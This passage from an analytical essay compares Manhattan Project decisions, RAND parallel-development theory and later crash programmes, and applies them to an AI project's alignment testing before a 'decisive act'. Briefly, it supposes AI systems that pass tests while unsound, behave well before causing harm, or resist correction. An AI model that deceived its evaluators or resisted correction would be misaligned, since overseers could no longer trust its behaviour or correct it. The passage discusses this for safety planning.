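Even then the new design took another year. On 7 August 1944 Groves gave General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, a revised timetable that forecast implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945, if the experiments went well, and a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945. The implosion forecast was a little optimistic, but the date for the gun bomb was almost exactly right.

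In the spring of 1945, Los Alamos settled on one implosion design and dropped the others because too little time remained to develop them. A group at the California Institute of Technology took over a standby programme.

### Which checks the project kept

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a bomb would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth, which might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans that could spread around the planet. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell Arthur Compton, his superior. Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The group did further calculations straight away and concluded that such a reaction was impossible.

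This check delayed the project very little, because a few physicists could do it on paper three years before the first test. Ord is glad that they did it but doubts that it was good enough. Secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the people doing the calculation wanted the bomb to go ahead. Ord suggests that a second team could have worked through the problem independently, and a "red team" could have made the strongest case for stopping.

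Ord supports this with a later mistake. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, Los Alamos scientists assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. A single error is weak evidence of how often such calculations fail. But these scientists had more time and better data than Teller's group, and they still overlooked an important reaction.

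The American calculation also did not restrain anyone else. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had never given a final answer when asked whether a chain reaction could be kept under control. If Teller's fear had been justified, a German bomb would have been as dangerous as an American one.

The other major check was the Trinity test of the implosion bomb on 16 July 1945. Groves had been reluctant to approve it because it would be expensive. The design worked, and the bomb exploded with the force of about 18,600 tons of TNT. The laboratory had badly underestimated its power, expecting about 1,000 tons in the autumn of 1944 and about 5,000 by the following spring.

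The uranium gun bomb had no such test before the attack on Hiroshima. According to Gosling, the scientists were confident enough to think one unnecessary. In December 1943 Segrè had found that the uranium pieces did not need to come together as fast as expected. Work on the plutonium gun, a much more demanding weapon, had already solved most of the engineering problems. Field tests in late 1944 removed some of the remaining doubts.

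Scarcity was probably another reason not to test the uranium bomb. Groves's timetable allowed for one by August 1945 and only one or two more by the end of the year, so a full test could have delayed the weapon by months. Plutonium bombs were coming much faster. Ord reports that in August 1945 the next one was about ten days away, with another to follow ten days later.

| | Uranium gun bomb | Plutonium implosion bomb |
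|---|---|---|
| Earlier experience | Long experience with artillery | Almost none |
| Main doubt before use | Whether there would be enough uranium-235 in time | Whether the design would work at all |
| Rough production time that a full test would use up | Two to five months | About ten days |
| Full test before use | No | Yes |

The project therefore tested the design it trusted less, which was also the one it could more easily spare for a test. The planners of a decisive act would be in a worse position than the designers of either bomb. They could not run a full test, because that would be the act itself. They would have to rely on tests of the parts, as the gun's designers did, but without a mature technology like artillery to draw on.

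Other safety work also lagged behind the hazard. In August 1944 a small chemical explosion threw plutonium into a chemist's face. The laboratory's health staff, already unhappy with how little other sites had learned about plutonium's effects on the body, started their own research. Until then they could check workers only by wiping the inside of their nostrils with filter paper and measuring its radioactivity. By January 1945 they could detect plutonium in urine, but they made this a routine test only after an experiment on a human subject in April, the same month that large shipments began to arrive from Hanford. In July they found that four people had more plutonium in their bodies than the laboratory considered safe.

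Experiments on critical masses were more dangerous still. One accident exposed four people to large doses of radiation, and another killed someone. Hawkins and colleagues observe that these experiments seem so safe when they go well that experimenters become overconfident. The health group's only authority over the experiments was to make sure that the experimenters knew the dangers.

### Preparing to drop a bomb that did not exist

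By March 1944 a group under the naval officer William Parsons had built two dummy bombs and begun testing them with B-29 bombers. One had the long shape of the plutonium gun bomb, which the project cancelled four months later. In September, when implosion still looked unlikely to work, Colonel Paul Tibbets began training the unit that became the 509th Composite Group. Its crews trained in Utah, dropping 5,500-pound dummies from modified B-29s.

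The group moved to the Pacific island of Tinian in June 1945. The US Navy had already built an enormous airfield there for the ordinary bombing of Japan, so the atomic project did not have to build a base from scratch. Preparing to deliver the bomb before it was finished was one of the project's safest overlaps, because the air force could have sent the aircraft and crews on other missions if the bomb had failed.

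Starting training before Trinity probably also saved a lot of time. About nine months passed between the start of training and the move to Tinian. If the air force had waited for Trinity and then trained for just as long, the group would have been ready in April 1946. A rushed programme might have taken less time, but hardly as little as the three weeks between Trinity and Hiroshima.

The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the Trinity test. Long preparations had removed nearly every practical reason for delay, which left little time for anyone to reconsider.

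### Why the work continued without a German bomb

Fear of Germany had also brought many of the scientists into the project. The physicist Otto Frisch, whose work with Rudolf Peierls started the British programme, later explained that the same idea had very probably occurred to some German scientists. Einstein, whose letter had first alerted Roosevelt, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

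The project was spending $100 million a month when the Allies learned how little progress Germany had made towards a bomb, and it did not slow down. Its purpose had already begun to change in August 1944, when Groves presented the delivery timetable and he and Marshall recognised that Germany might surrender before any bomb was ready, which would make Japan the probable target.

Harry Truman had even less opportunity to reconsider. He knew little about the project when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed him for about 45 minutes on 25 April and gave him a timetable for testing and using the bomb. Germany surrendered two weeks later.

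The Interim Committee met on 31 May to advise on the bomb's use and on post-war policy. Bush and Conant were members, and Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Lawrence served as scientific advisers. Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese first, but the others rejected the idea over lunch, partly because the bomb might fail. In June a committee of Chicago scientists chaired by James Franck warned that using the bomb on Japan without a demonstration would make an arms race inevitable. The scientific advisers disagreed, and the Interim Committee again recommended using the bomb without warning.

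Most of the people giving this advice had spent years building the bomb, and they were asked mainly how to use it, which suggests that momentum influenced their advice. But many officials also expected the war with Japan to last until the summer of 1946. They thought a blockade would take too long and an invasion would kill too many people. Someone with no connection to the project might have reached the same conclusion for those reasons.

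The better criticism is that nobody had scheduled a point at which the project's leaders would have to reconsider whether to continue, so none was due when the German threat disappeared. The review planned for late 1942 was about which methods to keep, and the need for a bomb was taken for granted.

Some of the scientists did stop work on a smaller wartime project. In 1943 they feared that Germany might use radioactive material to poison Allied food, and they began theoretical work on a similar weapon. According to Ord, they gave it up after further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try this. They had little to abandon, because they had built no factories and trained no crews.

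The atomic attacks on Japan were set to go ahead unless Truman stopped them. Groves had drafted the order of 25 July, which listed four possible target cities and told the air force to attack as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed. Crews bombed both Hiroshima and Nagasaki under that order. Truman stopped the attacks on 10 August, when he held back a third bomb after Japan offered to surrender on one condition.

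A project preparing a decisive act would face the same danger if it began because of a particular rival. Its leaders could reduce the danger by setting a date in advance to review the evidence about that rival, and by requiring a new decision to continue. The review would have to come before the final preparations, while stopping was still easy.

### Attempts to keep the bomb from spreading

The bombing of Japan led the Soviet Union to speed up its atomic bomb programme and Britain to restart its own, according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The United States needed a separate plan if it wanted to remain the only country with atomic weapons.

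One way to keep rivals from building a bomb was to control the supply of uranium. Ord reports that by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. This could only delay a rival, because lower-grade ore is common. Soviet forces also found uranium in Germany, which let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year sooner. Control over advanced chips, the usual modern suggestion for stopping rival AI projects, may run into a similar problem if rivals can manage with worse chips or already have a stock.

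Secrecy did not work either. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed information to the Soviet Union, including details of the implosion design. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin, who already knew about it, hardly reacted.

Some people saw early that the remaining hope was an agreement. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was finished, hoping to avoid an arms race. Churchill refused. Ord thinks Bohr's plan would have given up little, since Soviet spies were already collecting the secrets. On 30 September 1944 Bush and Conant told Stimson that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and that only international agreements could provide security after that.

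Little came of this while the bomb was being built. In Zaidi and Dafoe's list of the main proposals for international control, the next one after Bush and Conant's dates from November 1945, more than a year later. The Interim Committee favoured an agreement with inspections but did not produce a plan that diplomats could negotiate.

It did draft a law for controlling atomic energy inside the United States in July 1945, before the public knew that the bomb existed. But many scientists objected that the resulting bill gave the military too much power, and Truman withdrew his support. In the summer of 1946, Congress instead passed a law that created a civilian commission. Preparing rules in secret saved less time than the drafters must have hoped, because the people who had been left out could still reject them.

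The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer did much to shape, was the first detailed American plan for international control. It proposed an international authority to take over all the dangerous parts of atomic work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation and did not provide for immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June, telling delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He added penalties for violations and wanted to stop countries from vetoing them. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the controls came into force. Williams (2005) calls the plan revolutionary, and *The Baruch Plan*, a later study by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, describes it as a serious attempt at control.

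The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and controls afterwards. Its diplomats argued that they could not negotiate fairly while the Americans had the only bombs. The Americans would not give up their bombs until they could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The Soviet Union abstained when the Baruch Plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan was effectively dead. Talks continued, and according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a forum post from 2026, they dragged on until the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

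Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had lost hope in the plan. An earlier start, with a finished draft in 1945, would not have removed those obstacles. It might have helped if the Americans had presented the draft while the two countries were still allies, as Bohr wanted, but nobody can know.

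Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against applying this history too directly to AI. Private companies lead AI development, and AI is already spread widely through the economy. Verifying what a rival is doing with AI also looks harder than detecting a nuclear test or controlling the nuclear supply chain. But they think today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and have less completely opposed interests.

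The United States could have tried force or threats instead. In early 1946 Groves wrote that a truly realistic country would destroy the atomic plants of any power it did not fully trust before that power became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. The Truman administration adopted neither idea. In 1950 its main strategy paper, NSC 68, rejected preventive war because Americans would find it morally repugnant and an attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender.

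The practical objection was strong because the American arsenal was very small at first. Shortly after the war, officials estimated that the country could make about six uranium bombs and ten to twelve plutonium bombs a year, but they then decided to store the uranium instead of putting it into an obsolete design. In mid-1946 the country had about nine bombs, and it used two in tests that July. The United States was the only country with the weapon, but it had too few to force a huge country to give up its programme and keep it from starting again.

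The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Trinity. Bush and Conant had predicted the length of the American lead almost correctly. The Americans had more time than even Greenblatt's fairly hopeful Plan B allows an AI project, but when their lead ended they had neither an agreement with the Soviet Union nor a workable way to compel it.

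## Economic theory of parallel routes and overlapping steps

In the 1950s, economists began to turn the bomb project's methods into a general theory. Much of the work took place at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Planners of new aircraft and missiles were trying to specify a whole weapon before anyone had developed its parts. Klein and Meckling (1958), in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions*, argued that a developer should instead begin with work that could lead to many products, and narrow the choice as development went on.

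Klein (1962) explained in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* that engineers developing a fighter plane have to find out what is possible, whereas engineers building a bridge mostly apply what they already know. Of the six fighters RAND studied, four ended up with a different engine from the one planned, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe.

Klein's case for parallel routes depends on how cheaply a developer can judge a design. Suppose a system costs $100 million to develop. If the developer can't judge it without spending the whole sum, it may as well back the design that looks best on paper. But if it can learn most of what it needs to know for $15 or $20 million, it makes sense to start several designs and drop the weak ones. Klein compared this to eliminating suspects in a crime.

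Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, listed the conditions that favour parallel routes: the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Lenfle adds that Nelson used the bomb project as an illustration and stressed time pressure. When time was not very important, Nelson preferred more background research before development. The bomb project met all these conditions except low cost, since it took its routes to full-sized factories. Nelson allowed that fully developing several systems might sometimes be a good strategy.

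Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, gave three reasons for pursuing several approaches at once: to inform the final choice better, keep options open, and protect against a bad result. From studying real projects, they concluded that managers could collect the figures they needed to decide, and that ignoring those figures was costly.

### A worked example with fighter planes

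*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) explains and extends a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests show whether the design is good or poor, and each design has a 40% chance of being good. Finishing a good design takes another 20 months and $50 million, while finishing a poor one takes 50 months and $100 million. The air force finishes a good design if it finds one, and otherwise finishes a poor one.

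| Strategy | Average cost | Average time | Total if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

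In Nelson's example, developing two prototypes is both faster and cheaper than developing one. The second costs an extra $10 million, but it cuts the chance of having to finish a poor design from 60% to 36%. Adding more prototypes saves further time but raises the total cost. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, rejected this kind of theory in the early 1960s. He insisted that there was no trade-off between speed and cost, because the quickest approach was also the cheapest. In the example, that is true only of the step from one prototype to two.

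If a month's delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. If it costs $5 million, the best number rises only to five, and four are almost as good. Even an unlimited number of prototypes could not bring the average time below 40 months, because a good design takes that long. An AI project whose lead is shorter than its fastest possible route could not finish in time by adding more routes of the same kind.

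### Trying approaches one after another

Scherer added the last row of the table because Nelson had compared only prototypes built at the same time. An air force with more time could build one prototype, test it, and start another only if the first was poor, which is the cheapest and slowest strategy in the table.

Working in sequence has a further advantage when each test informs the next. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) analyses a designer looking for the right solution among several candidates, such as different shapes for a door lock. Each failure makes the remaining candidates more likely to be right, and a success makes further tests unnecessary. A designer who tests everything at once pays for every test, so working in sequence is better suited to expensive tests and working in parallel to slow ones. With ten equally likely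 candidates, the designer should test them all at once if a single test costs less than about a tenth of what waiting for another round would cost.

Between these extremes, the best plan is to test in batches, with the likeliest candidates first. Scherer's calculations also favour a mixture of parallel and sequential trials. For trials with only a 1% chance of success each, spreading them over two years was much more profitable than running them all in the first year. Spreading them over three or four years added little further profit.

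The best testing strategy is less clear when tests are unreliable, as alignment tests are. A 1999 draft of the paper by Loch and colleagues concluded that unreliable tests favour parallel testing, because the designer learns less between rounds. The published abstract concludes the opposite.

These models also assume that the designer can list the candidates in advance. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Sommer and Loch, 2004) simulates projects whose managers do not know at the start which factors will matter. It compares trial and error, in which a team changes its plans and even its goals as it learns, with selectionism, in which a project pursues several approaches independently and picks the best at the end. Trial and error did better when teams could not test their work in realistic conditions. Adding parallel trials could become less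 worthwhile as projects grew more complex, because teams learned less from each trial.

A project cannot rehearse a decisive act in full, so Sommer and Loch's result favours trial and error. This is a problem for alignment, because trial and error works only if the team survives its mistakes. The sensible compromise is to make the mistakes early, on weaker AI systems and in closed test environments, although some of what the team learns there may not apply to the final system.

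### How much time extra routes save

A simpler example shows how the savings shrink as routes are added. Suppose that each route takes between 24 and 48 months, with every time in this range equally likely, and that the routes do not affect one another. One route takes 36 months on average. The first success comes after an average of 32 months with two routes and 30 with three. For *n* routes the average is 24 + 24/(*n* + 1) months, so a fourth route saves only another 1.2 months. According to Lenfle, RAND's researchers similarly found that additional trials quickly lost value beyond three or four.

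The saving comes entirely from uncertainty about how long each route will take. If the range were 33 to 39 months, three routes would save a month and a half instead of six months.

The routes also need to be about equally promising for the second to save much time. If the second route takes between 36 and 60 months, it finishes first only one time in eight and saves an average of half a month, though it may still be worth having in case the first route fails completely. Conant's argument in 1942 was strong because the five methods looked about equally promising. Scherer notes that their apparent ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

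When a project needs every task to succeed, it can't finish before its slowest task. If three required tasks run in parallel and each takes 24 to 48 months, the project takes 42 months on average. A planner who promised to finish the project in 36 months, the average for a single task, would meet that date only one time in eight.

Giving one of the three tasks a second route brings the average down from 42 months to 40.8. Giving all three a second route brings it down to about 37. Extra alignment teams would therefore save a project little time if building and preparation for enforcement were just as likely to finish last. (The critique of this literature that Lenfle draws from the wartime record, that managers can combine routes as well as choose between them, would make extra routes somewhat more valuable than these figures suggest.)

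In a comment published with Klein's paper, Scherer warned that extra routes can also spread a few outstanding engineers too thinly, and that it is sometimes better to put the best people on one approach. Extra routes can also overload the managers who have to choose between them. Scherer had seen projects break down because engineers produced options faster than managers could compare them. More money would not quickly solve either problem, and both would affect a project with a lead of a few months.

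### Faults that several routes share

Parallel routes also protect a project against failure, provided they fail for different reasons. If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%.

Now suppose a hidden fault defeats all the routes at once 30% of the time. Each route still has a 50% chance of success overall, so anyone who examined the routes one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one of the three works falls to about 68%. In the 70% of cases without the fault, each route succeeds about 71% of the time and all three fail only about 2% of the time, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault.

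| Number of routes | Average time to first success, if all succeed | Chance that at least one works, if independent | The same, with a 30% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 months | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 32.0 months | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 30.0 months | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| 4 | 28.8 months | 93.8% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 28.0 months | 96.9% | 69.9% |

The project's chance of success cannot exceed 70%, however many routes it adds. Looking for the shared fault would help far more. If researchers cut the chance of that fault from 30% to 15%, three routes would succeed about 83% of the time. Adding a fourth route instead would raise the chance of success by only one percentage point.

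Scherer points out that trials become correlated when one organisation runs them all and prefers certain broad approaches. An AI company's alignment teams would probably share a base model, training data, tests and many beliefs about how such models work. An outside team with a different model and its own tests might add more protection than several more teams inside the company, even if its chance of success were lower.

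The theory also assumes that managers can recognise a success. Klein's cheap early tests are useful only if they reveal the qualities that matter. Scherer objected in 1962 that developers usually find out early whether a design can work, but find out how reliable it is only much later. Alignment researchers could likewise see quickly that a training method makes a model behave well in ordinary tests, but learn much later whether it still behaves well when it has the chance to do serious harm.

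If each alignment method has a 50% chance of producing a sound system, and the final test passes every sound system and one in ten unsound ones, a project with one method has a 5% chance of relying on an unsound system. With three independent methods and a random choice among those that pass, that chance rises to about 8%, because the project is more likely to have a system that passes. The chance of relying on a sound system rises much more, from 50% to about 83%, so the extra methods may well be worth having. If the methods that produced unsound systems also tended to be quicker, using the first one to pass would further increase the risk of relying on an unsound system.

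### When to start the next step early

Engineers and management researchers later developed a theory of overlapping steps. *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, by Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), went beyond the usual advice to overlap as much as possible. They warned that careless overlapping can increase effort and cost and make the product worse, and they applied their model to the development of pagers and car doors.

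Tahera, Earl and Eckert (2017), in *A method for improving overlapping of testing and design*, describe the model's two central ideas, which are how early the first step's result settles and how much the second step suffers if that result changes after the second step has begun. Overlapping works best when the result settles early and a change does little damage.

Suppose a project has a first step of 12 months and a second of 8, which together take 20 months in sequence. The project instead starts the second step at month 8, using a provisional result from the first. If that result holds, the work ends at month 16. If it changes at the very end of the first step, the second team starts again at month 12 and finishes at month 20. The average duration is therefore 16 + 4*p* months, where *p* is the chance of a restart.

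On these assumptions, overlapping never delays the project. Even if a restart is certain, the project finishes at month 20, just as it would if the steps were done in sequence, but wastes four months of the second team's work. Overlapping is an easy choice for someone like Groves, who had plenty of money and very little time.

Starting even earlier can delay the finish, though, because the provisional result is less reliable. If the chance of a restart is 10% for a start at month 8 but 70% for a start at month 4, the earlier start wastes more work on average and finishes at 17.6 months rather than 16.4.

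A change in the first step's result may require only a repair. The next table compares a repair that takes one extra month with a complete restart that takes four, again with the second step starting at month 8.

| | A change needs a repair | A change needs a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Result settles early (10% chance of a later change) | 16.1 months | 16.4 months |
| Result settles late (80% chance of a later change) | 16.8 months | 19.2 months |

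Overlapping steps worked well in some parts of the Manhattan Project and badly in others. Training Tibbets's crews early worked well because most of what they learned would be useful with either bomb design. The plutonium gun went badly because the decisive measurement arrived late and made the whole design useless. Without its spare tubes, DuPont would probably have had to start over at Hanford instead of making a repair.

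Tahera and colleagues add that tests are especially hard to overlap with the work that depends on them. Designers refine a measurement gradually, so their early estimates are usually a fair guide to the final figure, but a test can go well for months and then reveal an unexpected flaw. At the British diesel-engine company they studied, many changes came near the end of long tests and required substantial redesign, which is the worst combination in the table. The company often overlapped the work anyway, because engines or parts for testing arrived late and the engineers needed a new design before they could start the slow process of ordering parts for the next stage. A project with a rival close behind could easily end up with the same kind of unplanned overlap.

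Their remedy is to run computer simulations alongside the physical tests and start redesigning once the two sets of results agree. This works for engines because engineers understand the physics well enough to simulate it. An AI project could compare its predictions of a model's behaviour with the behaviour it observes, but even if they matched, it would have much less reason than the engineers to trust its predictions in situations it had never tested. Evidence of alignment is likely to come from tests that can reveal serious flaws late, so any step that relies heavily on that evidence is a poor candidate for an early start.

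### Early starts that cannot be undone

All these calculations assume that a wrong early start wastes money and work but can be undone. In the example with steps of 12 and 8 months, the second team threw away its work and began again. If it instead needs six months to undo its mistakes before restarting, the average becomes 16 + 10*p* months, and overlapping takes longer than working in sequence when the chance of a restart is above 40%. The longer the cleanup takes, the lower the chance of a restart must be for overlapping to save time. If nobody can undo the mistake, the formula no longer gives a finishing time.

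In a reply to Scherer, Klein argued that developers had much to gain by rushing aircraft and missiles into test, but that rushing them into production was "an entirely different matter". A developer can scrap a bad prototype and learn from it, but fixing a whole fleet that does not work is much harder.

Some preparations for a decisive act, such as hiring staff and drafting inspection rules, are easy to undo. Tools designed by an unverified AI system are harder to discard, because the project must first know that something is wrong. Carrying out the act may be impossible to undo, particularly if the system resists correction or a rival retaliates.

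When a step is irreversible, the project has to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of failure, rather than time against money. If each month of delay gives a rival a 2% chance of reaching a dangerous capability first, starting execution four months early avoids a risk of about 8%. If a failed intervention would be as bad as losing the race, the early start is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 8 percentage points to the chance of failure. A project that saved those four months by skipping its last alignment tests would find this hard to establish, because those tests could have measured the added risk.

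## Records of vaccine, missile and aircraft programmes

The downside of starting early depends on how often the early work proves wrong, and one wartime project isn't enough to estimate how often that happens. Other crash programmes add a little evidence. In 2020 one produced vaccines faster than most experts thought possible. Another, the F-35 fighter, went into production in 2007, and in 2025 its buyers were still waiting for combat-ready versions of its latest upgrade.

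### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The health and defence departments ran it together and aimed for 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021.

Two leaders of Operation Warp Speed, Slaoui and Hepburn (2020), wrote in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* that they wanted two vaccine candidates on each of four platforms, which are general vaccine technologies that developers can adapt to a new virus. Officials ended up announcing six candidates on three platforms, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

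| Platform | Used in a licensed vaccine before? | Candidates | Position at the end of January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA, which gives cells genetic instructions for a piece of the virus | No | Pfizer/BioNTech, Moderna | Both authorised in December 2020 |
| Viral vector, a harmless virus that carries such instructions | No | Janssen, AstraZeneca | Both in large trials |
| Protein, an injection of the piece itself | Yes | Novavax, Sanofi/GSK | Novavax in large trials, Sanofi/GSK not yet |

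The vaccine platform with the longest record finished last, so a government that had backed only proven technology would have had no vaccine that winter. Similarly, Groves would have had no uranium bomb in August 1945 if he had relied on the experts' favourite method. GAO later counted three authorised vaccines, the third of which was Janssen's. AstraZeneca's vaccine never received American authorisation, although other countries used it widely.

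The six candidates were less independent than they look, because all of them trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, its spike protein. If the spike had been a poor target, all six would probably have failed, and a seventh with the same target would not have helped.

The companies also overlapped their steps. A new vaccine normally goes through three phases of human trials, from phase 1, which usually involves fewer than 100 people, to phase 3, which can involve thousands. Companies tend to finish one phase and study the results before paying for the next, partly to limit their losses. Under Warp Speed, every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing phase 1. One company reviewed its data for three weeks before moving to phase 3, instead of the usual six months. At least half the companies began human trials before finishing certain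 animal studies, and some relied on results from older vaccines made on the same platform. One company picked a dose that was very likely to work without first finding the lowest effective dose, and accepted that it might be using more vaccine than necessary.

Meanwhile, factories were already making doses. Rainforest Journalism Fund reported during the trials that the programme had put more than $10 billion into eight candidates, much of it for doses that might have to be thrown away. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, so the early manufacturing could not have cost them more than that by then. This was less than 1% of the $2 trillion that Congress had provided in a single relief law that March. With the pandemic costing that much, saving a few months would have justified the spending on early manufacturing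 even if the doses had proved useless.

The companies kept the main safety checks in the same order. They all tested their vaccines in small groups before large ones, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required phase 3 results before it would authorise a vaccine. In *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Moncef Slaoui told Simunaci that the programme had worked out "the parts we can accelerate and those we shouldn't".

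The FDA did shorten this stage. It authorised the two mRNA vaccines after a median of about two months of follow-up, whereas a full licence typically requires at least six. But it knew from earlier vaccines that most adverse events appear within about six weeks. Nobody has a comparable figure for how long a misaligned AI system might behave well before doing something harmful, so an AI project could not shorten its final tests on the same grounds.

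Some problems appeared only after authorisation. By January 2021 doctors had reported about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. At that rate, a trial that gave 20,000 people one dose each would have produced less than one case on average. Because the harm was rare and the programme reached people gradually, the FDA was able to issue advice for people with allergies while vaccination continued.

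The first Americans received the Covid-19 vaccine on 14 December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. Sceptics had pointed out that developing a vaccine against a new pathogen had never taken less than four years. Part of the difference came from work done before the pandemic, including more than ten animal safety studies that one company already had of its platform.

Manufacturing went worse and held up vaccination, even though production had begun months early. According to BioCentury, Slaoui predicted at the launch that the programme would deliver a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which was about ten times too high. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses. They lacked trained staff and vial-filling plants, and one factory waited up to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. The government gave 18 supply contracts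 priority over other orders and arranged for military staff to do quality control.

### Atlas and Titan

The US Air Force developed its first intercontinental missiles in a similar rush in the 1950s. General Schriever's organisation had Convair develop the Atlas missile, and in 1955 it hired a second company, Martin, to develop Titan in case Atlas failed.

Atlas and Titan differed where the engineers were least certain. Atlas had a metal skin so thin that the missile needed internal pressure to keep its shape, and it lit all its engines on the ground because nobody knew whether a large engine would start reliably at high altitude. Titan had a conventional rigid structure and a second stage that started in flight. A flaw in either of Atlas's unusual features would probably not have affected Titan.

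Atlas failed its first two test flights in 1957 but succeeded on its third that December, and the Air Force put it on duty in the autumn of 1959. Titan arrived in 1962, so the duplication did not make the first missile available any sooner. By 1965 the Air Force had retired Atlas and the original Titan in favour of missiles that crews could launch faster. Titan's main lasting benefit was Titan II, a much-improved version that stayed in service until 1987.

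In 1955 no Atlas had flown, so nobody could know whether the original Titan would be needed. It looks like expensive, unneeded insurance only in hindsight, which is as misleading here as it was with uranium and plutonium. The work on Atlas also helped other projects, including Thor, a shorter-range missile that borrowed an engine design and other parts from it. According to *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, Thor entered development in December 1955 and reached its bases in June 1959.

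Schriever's organisation also overlapped steps within each missile programme. Builders started on the launch sites while engineers were still changing the missiles, and then had to alter what they had built. But when test missiles exploded, nobody was killed and engineers got data for the next one. The Pershing I missile programme of the 1960s is even stronger evidence for overlapping steps. The Army approved production more than two years before field testing began, and the programme still met its most important goals without significant delays or cost increases.

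In the mid-1950s, after production problems with the B-47 bomber, the Air Force adopted a policy of restricting aircraft production for 18 to 24 months until testing was complete. Its planners evidently thought the risk of not waiting was worth taking for missiles but not for most aircraft.

### The F-35

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. Development began in October 2001. The Pentagon bought the first production aircraft in 2007, before 1% of the flight tests were complete.

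It planned to catch up quickly. The table compares a plan GAO described in 2009 with the figures in GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013).

| Year | Aircraft bought, 2009 plan | Flight testing complete, 2009 plan | Aircraft bought, 2013 figures | Flight testing complete, 2013 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 62 | 9% | 58 | 2% |
| 2011 | 132 | 34% | 90 | 9% |
| 2012 | 241 | 62% | 121 | 22% |
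| 2013 | 360 | 88% | 150 | 34% |

The Pentagon more than halved its purchases, but testing slipped even more. In 2009 it expected to spend about $57 billion on aircraft before finishing development flight tests, and in 2013 it expected to spend $57.8 billion on fewer, more expensive planes. Slower buying reduced the number of aircraft that might need repairs but left about as much money at risk.

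Testing kept finding faults that engineers had to correct in aircraft already built. The programme office projected that fixing the aircraft from the first four annual contracts would cost about $900 million, or $15.5 million for each of the 58 US-owned aircraft. It expected to spend another $827 million fixing aircraft from the next six contracts. AIN's *Lockheed Martin Answers Critics Of F-35 Program* (July 2012) had put GAO's figure for the first four contracts at $373 million or more.

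These large sums are small compared with the programme's other added costs. The repairs came to about 8% of the cost of each early aircraft. Ten years of repairs, at $1.7 billion, equal about 1% of the growth in the programme's estimated cost, which rose from $233 billion in 2001 to almost $396 billion in 2012. The F-35's delay cost more than the repairs. By 2013 the armed services were spending about $8 billion to keep older fighters flying and buy extra ones.

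It is harder to say how much of the delay came from the overlap. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) names overlap as a major cause of the delays and cost growth, but it also names the Pentagon's decision to start in 2001 without knowing enough about the aircraft's technology or design. That would have hurt a more orderly programme too. The overlap probably made the problem worse, because the people who should have been developing advanced software kept having to fix earlier versions.

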